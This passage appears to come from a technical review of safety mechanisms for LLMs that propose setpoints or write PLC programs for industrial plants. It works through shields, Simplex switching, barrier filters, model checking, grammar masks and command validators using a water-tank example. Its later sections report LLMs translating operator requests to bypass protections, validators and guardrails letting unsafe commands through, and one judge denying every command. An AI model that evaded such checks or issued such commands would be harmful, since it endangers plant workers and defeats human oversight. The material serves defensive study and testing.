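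In longer runs of 10,000 steps, the explanations reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59 per cent, from an average of 42 per robot version to 17. This supports the view in the tutorial by Vyas and colleagues that an LLM corrects itself better when it is told why a proposal was rejected, though the evidence comes from one simulated robot. The planner still made some unsafe proposals, so the explanations couldn't replace the shield.

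The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step, which is believable because it only looks up answers that software computed beforehand. The reported 3 to 4 milliseconds for the LLM's translation looks implausibly short for a model of this size. The claim that the whole system fits into the robot's 20-millisecond control cycle depends on that figure. An industrial plant that changes setpoints every few minutes wouldn't need the LLM to be that fast.

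### Switching to a trusted controller

Simplex architectures pair an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. As Misra and colleagues describe it, the advanced controller stays in charge only while a trusted decision module can still keep the plant safe or hand control to the verified controller. A later version, Black-Box Simplex, suits an LLM because it relies on run-time checks and needs no knowledge of the advanced controller's internals.

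For the tank, the trusted controller could simply shut the inlet. Suppose the decision module checks the level once a minute and the valve takes half a minute to shut. In the worst case the inlet delivers 60 litres a minute and the drain removes only 10, so the level rises by 50 litres a minute. The module must switch at

950 − 50 × (1 + 0.5) = 875 litres

The proof works check by check. If the level is below 875 litres at one check, it is below 925 at the next. If the module then switches, the level rises by at most another 25 litres while the valve shuts, so it stays below 950. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the tank never trips, whatever the LLM requests.

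Under this scheme the overfill command, 60 litres a minute for ten minutes, starts normally. With the drain at its usual 20, the level is 840 litres after one minute and 880 after two, when the module shuts the inlet. A check that approves ten-minute commands in advance has to refuse this one, but Simplex lets it run while recovery is certain. The guarantee depends on the trusted controller being able to shut the inlet, so it fails if the valve sticks open. A usable design would also need to return control to the LLM only at a lower level, so that the two controllers don't alternate every minute, and to keep the tank from running dry.

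### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits a command gradually as the plant approaches a limit. Ames and Xu (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, describe the safe states by a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the tank, h = 950 − L, the remaining margin in litres. A simple form of the barrier condition is

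dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant chosen by the engineer. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. It follows that

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt)

which never reaches zero. A plant that starts inside the safe region therefore stays there. The tank's margin changes at the rate d − q, so the condition becomes a limit on the inlet flow:

q ≤ d + α(950 − L)

With α = 0.1 per minute, the limits in litres a minute are:

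| Level (litres) | Drain 20 | Drain 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 35 | 25 |
| 850 | 30 | 20 |
| 900 | 25 | 15 |
| 950 | 20 | 10 |

At 800 litres, these limits are the same as for a constant flow over ten minutes, because a flow that uses up a tenth of the margin in a minute would, at a constant rate, use up all of it in ten. The barrier condition lowers the allowed flow as the tank fills. With a drain of 20 and the highest flow allowed at each moment, the level after ten minutes is 950 − 150/e, or about 895 litres, and it never reaches 950.

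Software called a safety filter applies the condition. At each moment it solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that finds the input closest to the requested one that satisfies the condition. For a single inlet, the answer is the smaller of the requested flow and the limit. The filter would first cut the overfill command's 60 litres a minute to 35, then lower the flow further.

The condition works only if the command directly affects the margin's rate of change. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such filters, points out that otherwise the input drops out of the inequality. This would happen if the LLM set how fast the inlet valve moves rather than the flow through it. The valve's current position would then determine how fast the tank is filling at that instant, whatever the LLM commanded. Higher-order barrier functions handle this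 by also limiting how quickly the rate of change can change.

A plant can stay within its limits and still run unsteadily. An LLM could switch the inlet between 0 and 20 litres a minute every few minutes without breaking the barrier condition, which would disturb every process downstream. Du and Chan outline what a stability guarantee would need. If the underlying control loop tolerates bounded disturbances, and the LLM's error stays within a bound with high probability, the plant's deviation from normal also stays bounded. That bound grows with the LLM's error and with the time between its answers. They call this a design template, not a theorem, because the assumptions have to be proved for each system, and they consider the general lack of such proofs the field's central open problem.

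### Checking a PLC program before loading

On the engineering route, a model checker can examine a PLC program before anyone loads it. Fakih and colleagues used one on LLM-written programs. The checker searches every state that the program can reach under every sequence of inputs. An invented program for the tank contains two lines:

```
IF level >= 900 THEN inlet := FALSE; END_IF;
IF start_button THEN inlet := TRUE; END_IF;
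```

The requirement is that the inlet is off at the end of every scan in which the level is 900 litres or more. Starting from the program's initial memory, the checker works out the result of one scan for each possible combination of inputs, tests the requirement, and adds any new memory state to a list. It then repeats this for every state on the list until no new ones appear. It soon finds a violation at 900 litres with the start button pressed, because the second line undoes the first, and reports those inputs as a counterexample. A tester who only pressed the button at low levels would have missed the fault. If the programmer swaps the two lines, the checker can prove that the requirement always holds.

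The proof shows that the program commands the inlet to shut at 900 litres, but not that the level stays below 950, because it covers only the program. To prove the 950-litre limit, the engineer would have to add a model of the tank and the valve's closing time, and the checker would search the combined states of the program and the model.

Another method, deductive verification, uses logic to prove statements about a program without listing its states. In *A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers*, Salari, Enoiu and colleagues applied it to 13 program units from an industrial brake control system. A tool translated each unit into Python. An LLM drafted parts of the verification code, and people completed it and wrote the final contracts, which state what must be true before and after each function runs. The verifier proved the contracts for all 13 units, but for one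 of them the proof covered an abstract version of the requirements instead of the translated program.

The proofs did not cover timing. A PLC timer typically switches on after its input has been true for a set time, but Salari and colleagues reduced it to a single value, expired or not. They also explain that timers differ between suppliers. Suppose a timer is set to five scans, and its input is true for two scans, false for one, and then true again. A standard timer restarts its count after the interruption and switches on at the end of the eighth scan. Some suppliers' timers keep the earlier count and switch on at the end of the sixth. A proof that leaves out elapsed time can't detect this difference, which could matter for a brake.

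### How the guarantees fail

The run-time guarantees and the winning region depend on the same step. In a state x from which the plant can stay safe, the mechanism finds an action u that leads to another such state for every disturbance w in the model. The guarantees fail if any part of this step is wrong.

**Wrong model or unmodelled disturbance.** Suppose the barrier filter assumes a drain of 20 litres a minute, the real drain is 10, and the LLM always requests the maximum flow. With α = 0.1, the level rises at

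20 + 0.1(950 − L) − 10 = 0.1(1050 − L)

litres a minute. Starting from 800 litres, the tank trips after 9.2 minutes. A hose that adds 10 litres a minute without the filter's knowledge has the same effect. Ames (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, shows that under a disturbance the plant can still stay within a larger, relaxed region. For the tank, the relaxed limit is the old one plus the error divided by α, or 950 + 10/0.1 = 1,050 litres. That is no help in a tank that holds 1,000. With α = 1 the overshoot shrinks to 10 litres, so a filter with its limit set at 940 would keep the level below the trip.

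**The state estimate can be wrong.** If the level sensor reads 30 litres low, the filter holds the reading below 950 but lets the real level approach 980. An engineer can subtract the largest likely sensor error from the limit if the error has a known bound. In supervisory control, the similar problem is an event that the supervisor can't observe. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) gives the classical theorem that a supervisor exists if and only if the specification is controllable and observable. A specification is observable if, whenever two event sequences look the same to the supervisor, the same decision is right for both. The argument resembles the proof by Taukoor and colleagues that command text alone can't determine a verdict. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, add that when some events are unobservable,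 there is generally no single least restrictive supervisor, so the engineer has to choose among several that each block something different.

**State explosion.** The number of states multiplies with every component. In an example from Wonham and colleagues, ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, states together. Dividing each of the 113 variables in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant into only ten bands would give 10¹¹³ combinations, far too many to list. Engineers can avoid one large calculation by computing a separate supervisor for each rule and running them side by side. However, Ramadge and Wonham warn that supervisors that each let the plant finish its work may together bring it to a standstill, and ruling this out can require the large calculation after all. Rodríguez and Sánchez kept their model small by using the shield only to correct actions. They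 argue that a complete controller for the robot would be too cautious, too simplified or too large to compute.

**Computation too slow.** A shield's heavy computation takes place before operation, but a barrier filter or a digital twin has to calculate while the plant moves. If the barrier filter recalculates every T minutes and holds the flow in between, the level rises by at most

αT(950 − L)

litres before the next calculation. This is less than the remaining margin only if αT < 1. With α = 0.1, the filter has to recalculate within ten minutes, and with α = 1 within one. The larger α that reduced the overshoot therefore demands a faster computer and a faster valve.

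A twin can approve an unsafe command if its forecast horizon is too short. Suppose the inlet pump overheats at flows below 30 litres a minute, and the plant's rules don't allow the LLM to stop it. At 840 litres, a twin that looks ten minutes ahead predicts that a flow of 30 will bring the tank to 940, so it approves the command. The tank trips one minute after the forecast ends. No permitted flow could have prevented this, because even the lowest exceeds the drain. A longer horizon only postpones the problem. It is better to require every forecast to end in a state from which a verified fallback can keep the plant safe. Computing the winning region for this tank would show at the design stage that no level is safe indefinitely, so the engineer would know to give the supervisor authority to stop the pump.

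**The barrier filter can run out of safe actions.** With the same pump, it needs a flow of at least 30 and at most 20 + 0.1(950 − L) litres a minute, and above 850 litres no flow satisfies both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of such filters, whose quadratic programs can have no solution when safety conditions conflict with what the actuators can do. For linear systems, the paper gives tests that show in advance in which region a solution always exists. Outside that region, the filter has no output to send, so the engineer has to specify beforehand what happens to the inlet. If the filter holds the last flow, the level keeps rising until the safety instrumented system trips the plant.

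## Experiments on generated programs and structured output

A guarantee about an output's form or behaviour doesn't determine how often an LLM produces something an engineer can use. Researchers have measured that rate mainly for PLC programs, because they can compile, test and verify a program without connecting it to a plant. The reported success rates range from 0 to 100 per cent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the experiments counted as success.

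The easiest standard for a generated program to meet is compilation, which checks its grammar, names and types. Tests are harder to pass because they run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Some experiments instead use a verifier to try to prove a stated property, or have a person or a second LLM judge whether the program does what was requested. A program can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

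### LLM4PLC

Fakih and colleagues published the loop of compiler, model checker and LLM in January 2024, so their results are dated. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Code Llama, an open model for programming. Their software returned only one compiler error to the LLM in each round, because a missing semicolon can cause further errors on later lines.

The tasks came from OSCAT, an open-source library of PLC functions. Of the 636 files that compiled with MATIEC, an open-source compiler, the researchers used 596 to fine-tune Code Llama and held back 40 for testing. Given only a bare request, Code Llama wrote no program that compiled. After the researchers added fine-tuning, the compiler loop and an example program in the prompt, the larger Code Llama wrote programs that compiled for 29 of the 40 test files (72.5 per cent). Because the test set is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval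 is wide, from about 57 to 84 per cent.

The paper calls this figure a pass rate, but it counts only programs that compiled. The researchers give no rate for programs that passed the model checker. They also asked people with PLC experience to score some of the code from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it. GPT-4's correctness score rose from 2.25 on its own to 7.75 with the full loop. The larger Code Llama's score rose from 2.25 to 6.5, although Code Llama's programs compiled more often than GPT-4's.

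An example from the paper shows how the two measures can differ. The researchers had a program written for the storage rack of a miniature factory. Under the plan, the arm should set off if someone presses the red button and the arm isn't already holding a part. The first draft declared a variable as a tuple, a type that the compiler rejected. It also tested only the button, not whether the arm was holding a part. No compiler would catch this second fault, because the incomplete condition is still valid code. After the compiler and model-checker rounds, the program had both corrections, and the researchers ran the verified version on the miniature factory.

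### AutoPLC and vendor compilers

Siemens, CODESYS and other suppliers each have a dialect of Structured Text with functions the others lack, so a program that compiles with MATIEC may not load into a real controller. *AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore connected the LLM to two suppliers' own programming environments.

AutoPLC first asks the LLM for a plan in ordinary language. For a control task, the plan describes the machine's states and what moves it from one to the next. The software then retrieves three similar programs from a library and suggests supplier functions that might be useful. The LLM writes the program, the supplier's compiler checks it, and the LLM gets up to three rounds to repair the faulty passages. It corrects errors in the declarations first, because one undeclared name can cause many later errors. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the LLM, a task took 52 seconds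 and cost 13 US cents on average.

Yang and colleagues compared AutoPLC with the LLM it uses alone, GPT-4o alone, and an automated version of LLM4PLC that used GPT-4o. The first four rows give the percentage of tasks that compiled.

| Task set | Tasks | Claude alone | GPT-4o alone | Automated LLM4PLC | AutoPLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAT, for CODESYS | 718 | 58 | 35 | 31 | 93 |
| Siemens function library | 151 | 15 | 9 | 7 | 93 |
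| Siemens competition tasks | 45 | 27 | 20 | 9 | 91 |
| Agents4PLC benchmark | 23 | 78 | 83 | 36 | 100 |
| Agents4PLC, formally verified | 23 | 52 | 43 | 5 | 78 |

The automated LLM4PLC did worse than GPT-4o without any loop. Yang and colleagues found that MATIEC sometimes reported errors in correct code, which led the LLM to change code that didn't need fixing. GPT-4o also had trouble writing valid formal models and specifications for the model checker. The original LLM4PLC used a fine-tuned model and let engineers step in, so this isn't a fair replication. But it shows that a check with false alarms can make an LLM's programs worse.

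Most of AutoPLC's gain came from the retrieved programs and the repair rounds. On the Siemens function library, the compilation rate fell from 93 to 60 per cent without the retrieved programs, and to 66 per cent without the repairs. The retrieval library came from the same collections as the test tasks. For each task, the software excluded any entry whose name contained the task's name or was contained in it, but similar code under another name could remain. Yang and colleagues defend this overlap as realistic, since real projects also contain earlier work on similar problems. A company with no such library should expect a lower compilation rate.

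The researchers also ran the programs for 71 OSCAT tasks where both AutoPLC and MapCoder, a general-purpose system using the same LLM, had produced code that compiled. AutoPLC's program passed every test in 35 tasks, and MapCoder's in 34. The two systems passed 76 per cent of individual test cases, but a program that fails even one is still faulty. The selection probably favoured easier tasks, since both systems had to produce programs that compiled. Even so, about half the programs that passed the supplier's compiler gave at least one wrong answer.

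Five people with PLC experience read 41 of the programs that compiled and rated them on a scale from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.18 for correctness and 4.53 for safety. Their comments are more useful to a plant engineer than these averages. One program did not guard against a frequency of zero or below, which could cause a runtime error. Another controlled a reversible motor and treated the push button's state as the relay's state. A relay takes time to act, so the program might allow reverse before the forward relay has released. Neither a grammar nor a compiler would find that fault, but an interlock in the PLC or the motor's wiring could contain it.

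### Training on compiler feedback

Compiler feedback can also improve the LLM before anyone uses it. In *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback* (2024), Haag, Fuchs and their Siemens colleagues started with Phi-3, an open 14-billion-parameter model. They first trained it on about 1,300 example programs, mostly Python exercises that GPT-4 had translated into Structured Text.

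They then repeated the following cycle nine times:

1. The model writes 15 programs for each request.
2. A compiler marks every program that fails as bad.
3. GPT-3.5 reads the programs that compile and marks each as good or bad according to whether it does what the request asked.
4. Training pairs each good program with the bad ones and adjusts the model to prefer the good one.

On 200 test requests, the share of programs that compiled rose from 7 per cent for the original model to about 70 per cent for the trained model, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-3.5. In the final evaluation, GPT-4 acted as the judge and accepted only about 56 per cent of the trained model's programs that compiled, so about 39 per cent of all its programs passed both checks.

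Haag and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge during training and GPT-4 in the evaluation, so that no model would evaluate its own work. But both judges received the same prompt, which allowed them to "tolerate minor mistakes or errors", and they may miss the same faults. Training would not correct a fault that GPT-3.5 missed, and GPT-4 might then miss it in the evaluation too. Nobody ran the programs, and the researchers recommend adding unit and functional tests.

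Training is a weaker form of containment than a token mask or a compiler in the loop. It makes valid programs more likely but does not rule out invalid ones, so an application still has to compile every new program before using it.

### Charts under a token mask

*LLM4SFC* (Glick, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) used a token mask on a different PLC language, the sequential function chart, which divides a process into steps joined by conditional transitions. For the tank, a Fill step could open the inlet, and the transition to a Hold step could require a level of at least 900 litres. The actions inside the steps are often written in Structured Text.

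Files in the standard format for these charts are long because they contain a great deal of layout data. The Bosch researchers replaced this format with a shorter one that lists only the steps, actions, transitions and variables. The token mask enforces the shorter format, and an ordinary program converts the result back into a standard file. The researchers had 2,390 charts from 34 manufacturing projects and used 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent for choosing among trained versions and 10 per cent for testing.

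For the open models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, the mask raised the share of valid charts from about 15 to about 70 per cent. Adding three similar charts to the prompt raised it from about 40 to about 70 per cent. The commercial models lost less without the mask. The table gives some results for each model's best configuration. A chart is "valid" if it fits the format and its Structured Text parses, and "safe" if it also passed a structural check. The intent score estimates how well the chart matches the request, and higher scores are better.

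| Model | Valid (%) | Safe (%) | Intent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99 | 99 | 0.914 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 | 95 | 0.901 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95 | 86 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 82 | 78 | 0.918 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66 | 63 | 0.921 |

The comparison between commercial models (the first three rows) and open ones is uneven. Glick and colleagues generated ten charts per request with the commercial models and five with the open ones, and they could fine-tune only the open models.

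A third of one model's charts were invalid even with a mask. A mask guarantees the format only of finished text, so some of these charts may have reached the length limit before they were complete. Errors in the Structured Text explain very few of the failures, because nearly every chart that fitted the format also had actions that parsed.

"Safe" here means only that a model checker confirmed that the chart can reach its final steps and that parallel branches start and finish together. The model leaves out the conditions on the transitions. If an LLM wrote 990 litres instead of 900 in the tank's chart, the chart would still pass, but the tank would trip at 950 before the Fill step ended. The check also counted a chart as unsafe if the model checker hadn't finished within six hours. Such timeouts made up 79 per cent of the failures for one of the Qwen models, so its charts may be less faulty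 than its score suggests.

The intent score comes from a neural network trained on the same collection of charts. It hardly separates the models, which all scored between 0.89 and 0.93. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 even though a third of its charts were unusable, because the score also covered invalid charts. The requests also matched the answers unusually well, because the researchers made them from descriptions that GPT-4o had written of the existing charts. An engineer describing a machine that nobody has programmed yet would probably leave out details that the LLM needs.

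### How much time a mask adds

The decoder must wait for the mask before it can choose each token. Li and colleagues measured this delay for several existing engines and for their parser stack classification, which prepares the masks in advance. The table gives the average delays for the Llama 3 vocabulary on a single processor thread. The last column multiplies the JSON figure by 30, a plausible number of tokens for a tank message.

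| Engine | Java, ms per token | JSON schemas, ms per token | 30-token JSON message |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 310 | 26 | 0.8 s |
| GreatGramma | 21 | 8.6 | 0.26 s |
| LLGuidance | 1.4 | 0.07 | 2 ms |
| Parser stack classification | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.07 ms |

LLGuidance adds no noticeable delay to a short command that the LLM takes seconds to produce. The delay from slower engines matters more for long programs. At 310 milliseconds per token, computing the masks for a 1,000-token Java program would take more than five minutes. None of the tests used a PLC language, but Structured Text, like Java, has a full programming grammar, so its figures are likely to be closer to Java's than to JSON's.

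The delay also depends on how the company runs the LLM. Li and colleagues chose very small models, which generate tokens quickly, to make any extra delay stand out. In these tests, generation with parser stack classification was nearly as fast as generation without a mask. The mask takes up a smaller share of the total time when the model is larger, but a larger share when many requests are processed in one batch.

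The cost moves to the preparation. For Llama 3, a JSON schema took 28 seconds and about 3 gigabytes of memory to prepare on average. The Java grammar took nearly eight minutes, and the grammar for the database language SQL took 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes. Compared with LLGuidance, the method saves about 70 microseconds per token on JSON, so it recovers its 28 seconds after

28.3 / 0.0000704 ≈ 402,000 tokens

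or some 13,000 tank messages. That is worthwhile for a schema that never changes. It would be a poor choice for an application that rebuilds the schema before every request to leave out the tags of locked equipment, since each command would have to wait 28 seconds.

### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

A mask changes the text the LLM would have written, and researchers disagree about whether this damages the content as well as correcting the form. Li and colleagues compared answers with and without masks on three kinds of task, using models with at most 1 billion parameters. A JSON answer was correct only if it matched the reference exactly, a SQL query had to return the right data, and a program in Go, a general programming language, had to pass its tests. The table gives the percentage of first answers that were correct.

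| Task | Mask | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 3 270M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | None | 55.6 | 64.7 | 28.3 |
| JSON | Any valid JSON | 56.6 | 64.7 | 29.3 |
| JSON | The task's own schema | 68.7 | 67.7 | 56.6 |
| SQL | None | 23.1 | 21.1 | 0.4 |
| SQL | SQL grammar | 24.9 | 21.2 | 1.4 |
| Go, 160 problems | None | 5.6 | 8.8 | 0.6 |
| Go, 160 problems | Go grammar | 5.6 | 8.8 | 0.6 |

Masks never lowered the score in these experiments. They helped most where the models had been getting the fields wrong, which a schema can correct. They made no difference on the Go problems, presumably because the programs had the wrong logic, which forcing them into valid Go couldn't fix.

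Writing out the steps of a calculation can improve an LLM's result, because the later tokens build on them. The tank message starts with the tag and the setpoint and leaves no room for such steps, so the LLM has to output a flow before it has worked out how much space is left in the tank. Tasks such as filling in the fields of a JSON object from a description depend much less on intermediate steps, so they don't settle the argument about reasoning.

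Glick and colleagues shortened their chart format partly because earlier research indicated that strict format requirements can affect an LLM's performance. Geng and colleagues, however, found that masks slightly improved accuracy on reasoning tasks, including school mathematics problems. The two findings are compatible if the harm comes from a lack of room for intermediate steps rather than from the mask itself. A fair experiment has to give the LLM the same room for those steps with and without the mask, and change nothing else.

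For the tank, an engineer could add a text field called "working" in front of the setpoint, so that the LLM could calculate the highest safe flow there before choosing a flow. The grammar should limit the field's length, and the gateway should ignore the field when it checks the command.

### What a proof leaves to the specification

A formal proof is stronger evidence than compilation and, unlike a test suite, covers every input, but it applies only to the properties someone wrote down. On the 23 Agents4PLC tasks, AutoPLC's programs all compiled, and the verifier proved the required properties for 18 of them. Yang and colleagues didn't attempt proofs for their own 914 tasks because no public specifications existed and writing them would have taken too many resources.

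In LLM4PLC, software translates the engineer's requirements into the model checker's language, using a feedback loop like the one for the program. Such a loop can correct a specification that the model checker can't read, but it can't detect when a readable specification differs from what the engineer meant.

Suppose the tank has two level sensors, and the engineer asks for the inlet to shut if either of them reads 900 litres. The LLM misunderstands and writes a program that shuts the inlet only when both do. If the same LLM also writes the specification, it may repeat the misunderstanding:

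| | Condition for shutting the inlet |
|---|---|
| Engineer's request | level_1 ≥ 900 or level_2 ≥ 900 |
| Program | level_1 ≥ 900 and level_2 ≥ 900 |
| Specification | level_1 ≥ 900 and level_2 ≥ 900 |

The model checker proves that the program meets the specification. If one sensor then sticks at 800 litres, the inlet stays open until the tank trips. A specification written separately by a person would probably have exposed the error, because the proof would have failed in a state where only one sensor reads 900.

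In the brake control study by Salari and colleagues, people revised the contracts that an LLM had drafted. Many of the first versions failed verification because they were too weak, too strong or a poor match for the translated code. The verifier's counterexamples showed, for instance, that a contract had left out the rule that a reset signal overrides a set signal. The researchers reviewed every contract from the LLM before accepting it.

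Once the contracts were ready, each proof took between 22 and 32 seconds, which is fast enough to repeat after every change to a program. The researchers proved all 13 units, but this doesn't imply a 100 per cent success rate for such systems, because they had left out units that the verifier couldn't handle, such as those containing suppliers' blocks with hidden internal state. Six of the 13 units had a full model of the original diagram, six had a partly simplified one, and one was proved only against abstract requirements.

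Two pieces of code printed in the paper show that a successful proof can mean little if the contract or the model is too simple. In the first, a function must return the same value as its specification, but its body calls that specification, so the proof can't fail, whatever the brake program does. The second is the simplified timer. Its contract requires that the timer is not expired while its input is off and that, once expired, it stays expired while the input is on. The model meets this contract but expires as soon as the input comes on, even though the timer is meant to delay a signal until a fault has lasted three seconds.

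An engineer can look for such gaps by planting faults in the program and repeating the proof. If someone removes the delay from a brake program and the verifier still reports success, the contract does not cover timing. In a demonstration, Salari and colleagues instead left the program unchanged and reversed a condition in the contract, and the verifier returned a counterexample. This confirms that the verifier detects a contradiction between program and contract, but only a fault planted in the program can reveal a requirement missing from the contract.

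## Tests that feed validators prepared commands

Engineers can also use planted faults to test a validator that checks an LLM's commands before they reach a running plant. They write a set of commands, pair each one with a plant state, and decide in advance whether the validator should allow it. They then compare the validator's verdicts with those decisions. The test needs no plant and often no LLM, and it can include situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for.

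In such a test, a miss is an invalid command that the validator allows, and a false refusal is a valid command that it rejects. Recall is the share of invalid commands that it rejects, so a validator with no misses has a recall of 100 per cent. A validator that rejected everything would also have a recall of 100 per cent, so the test set should include valid commands too.

### Crafted proposals for a plant-diagram validator

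Schall ran an error injection study on the validator that searches a graph of the plant diagram. For each scenario, it also applies a rubric that lists forbidden actions. The validator is part of a four-layer system in which the LLM works only in the Monitor layer, which observes the plant and can't act on it. Software merges control-system readings, measurement histories, plant diagrams and operating procedures into documents for the LLM to read. Deterministic Verification and Execution agents make the safety-critical decisions.

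The study used 43 crafted proposals, and the validator had 100 per cent recall on the failure types it covers. These are structural errors that the graph search can find, such as an unknown tag, and actions that the rubric forbids. The test is a useful check that the software works as designed, because a graph search can follow an arrow the wrong way or fail to match a tag with a missing hyphen. But a harmful proposal outside the covered types would not lower the recall. The tank's overfill command, for example, has no structural error, so it would count as a miss only if the rubric forbade it.

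In a second experiment, an LLM wrote the proposals. Three of the five synthetic scenarios came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a standard test since 1993. The other two involved a reactor and a dryer. Over 50 runs, the share with an unsafe proposal ranged from 10 to 70 per cent depending on the scenario. The validator again caught every invalid proposal of the covered types.

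The difference between scenarios may be smaller than it looks. If each scenario had ten runs, 70 per cent means seven unsafe runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 35 to 93 per cent. One unsafe run in ten has an interval from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. Even so, the 70 per cent figure suggests that in some situations most of an LLM's proposals could be unsafe, and the plant would depend heavily on the validator to catch them.

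### Commands that need opposite verdicts

After their proof about command text, Taukoor and colleagues tested LLM judges in an experiment. They wrote 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door. The two cases in a pair contain the same command but different plant states, and the command is acceptable in only one of them. For example, a judge should allow "Set pump speed to 45 percent" when the pump door is locked and deny it when the door is unlocked. In 12 of the pairs, the two states differ in a single value.

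The full test had 50 cases, including the 30 in the pairs. The correct verdict was "deny" in 33 cases and "allow" in 17. Each LLM judged every case from the command alone, then with the plant's rules added to the prompt, and finally with the plant state added too. It answered five times at each stage, and the researchers scored the most frequent verdict. The last two columns of the table follow from the reported accuracies and denial rates.

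| Judge | Pairs right, command only | Pairs right, with rules | Pairs right, with rules and state | Invalid commands allowed, with state (of 33) | Valid commands refused, with state (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Rule evaluator | – | – | 15 | 0 | 0 |

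Without the state, the two prompts in a pair are identical, so a model could get both verdicts right only by luck. The three successes in those columns all came from models that changed their answer between repeats. With the state, Mistral Small came close to the rule evaluator, a program that applies the rules directly, but allowed one command that the rules forbid. These are small open models, well behind the best available in 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current LLM would do with the same information.

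Ordinary accuracy would have given a misleading ranking. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied everything and was 66 per cent accurate, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and was 34 per cent accurate. Neither could distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one, and their ranking would reverse if the test contained more valid commands than invalid ones. Even when the models were also given the state, Llama's accuracy (68 per cent) was higher than Mistral 7B's (56 per cent) because Llama denied nearly everything. Under pair scoring, a validator that always gives the same answer scores zero.

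Mistral 7B got both verdicts right in four of the 15 pairs and gave the same verdict twice in the other 11, so it never got both wrong. Coin tosses would get both right in 3.75 pairs on average, about as many as Mistral 7B did, but they would get both wrong equally often. Mistral 7B's verdicts therefore seem to have depended on the state in a few cases and not in the rest.

Taukoor and colleagues checked this with a state-swap control. They swapped the state values within each pair and left the rest of the prompts unchanged, which reversed the correct verdicts. Mistral Small then got 14 pairs right, Qwen 11, Mistral 7B four and Llama one. No model gave the old verdicts for both cases in any pair. The verdicts therefore followed the values, but the researchers caution that this doesn't separate reasoning from pattern matching. A model could deny any command when the prompt lists an unlocked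 door, whether or not the door matters to that command. The test has no cases with irrelevant variables, which would reveal this.

When the models had the rules but not the state, Qwen gave no usable verdict in 37 of the 50 cases and Llama gave none in 15. The prompt offered only "allow" and "deny", and some replies mentioned that values were missing. The researchers repeated this stage with a limit of 1,024 tokens instead of 256. Both models then reached a verdict in every case, but Qwen got only three pairs right and Llama none, and their verdicts again differed between repeats. A higher token limit doesn't supply the missing information, and an application should let the model answer that it cannot decide.

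### Rules in the prompt and content guardrails

The rules did help the models detect out-of-range values, which requires no information about the plant's state. An ordinary range check would detect them without an LLM. In a larger set of commands, 35 contained a value outside the permitted range. Mistral 7B denied eight of these from the text alone and 32 when it also had the rules. Without the rules, Mistral Small denied all 35, but it also denied all 49 commands in a group labelled harmless. With the rules, it still denied all 35 and allowed 31 of the harmless ones.

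Taukoor and colleagues also tested whether a written instruction could make an LLM refuse unsafe requests. In their test, Mistral 7B translated operators' requests into proposed changes for the controller. With the instruction, it translated 7 out-of-range requests instead of 30, and 66 requests to bypass a protection instead of 83. It still translated all ten requests that claimed an approval without evidence. Many bad proposals would therefore still have reached the next check.

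Content guardrails are separate models that flag potentially harmful text. The researchers gave two of them only the command text. The table shows how many commands each one flagged.

| Command | Number tested | Llama Guard 3 | Granite Guardian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to bypass a protection | 87 | 53 | 85 |
| Asks for an out-of-range value | 35 | 4 | 27 |
| Claims an unproven approval | 10 | 1 | 7 |
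| Breaks an interlock in some plant states | 28 | 0 | 12 |
| Labelled harmless | 49 | 2 | 26 |

Llama Guard flagged none of the commands that can break an interlock, because a command such as setting a pump to 45 per cent doesn't sound harmful. Granite Guardian flagged 43 per cent of them, but it also flagged 53 per cent of the commands labelled harmless, so its flags don't help identify commands that can break an interlock. The harmless labels assume that guards are in place and interlock conditions are met, and some would be wrong in other plant states. These counts are therefore not error rates for physical safety. A guardrail can help catch requests to bypass a protection, but at Granite Guardian's setting an operator would see about half of ordinary commands flagged.

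### The offline ADMIT test

Vyas and Mercangöz tested their ADMIT gates offline on 20 cases, one for each fault scenario in their simulated chemical plant. Each case used the plant's condition at the moment the monitoring software confirmed the fault. A test program submitted a predefined inadmissible proposal in every case, and the gates blocked 12 of the 20.

| Outcome | Proposals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
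| Blocked at T0 (record integrity) | 4 | Tried to bypass a protective function |
| Blocked at T1 (evidence) | 6 | Asked for reactor venting or emergency cooling without the required evidence |
| Blocked at T3 (admissibility) | 2 | Left out procedure steps for a setpoint change |
| Not blocked | 8 | None given |

Vyas and Mercangöz don't explain why the other eight got through. They write that the test illustrates how the gates reject specified violations of authority, evidence and procedure, and is not a statistical estimate of safety for arbitrary proposals.

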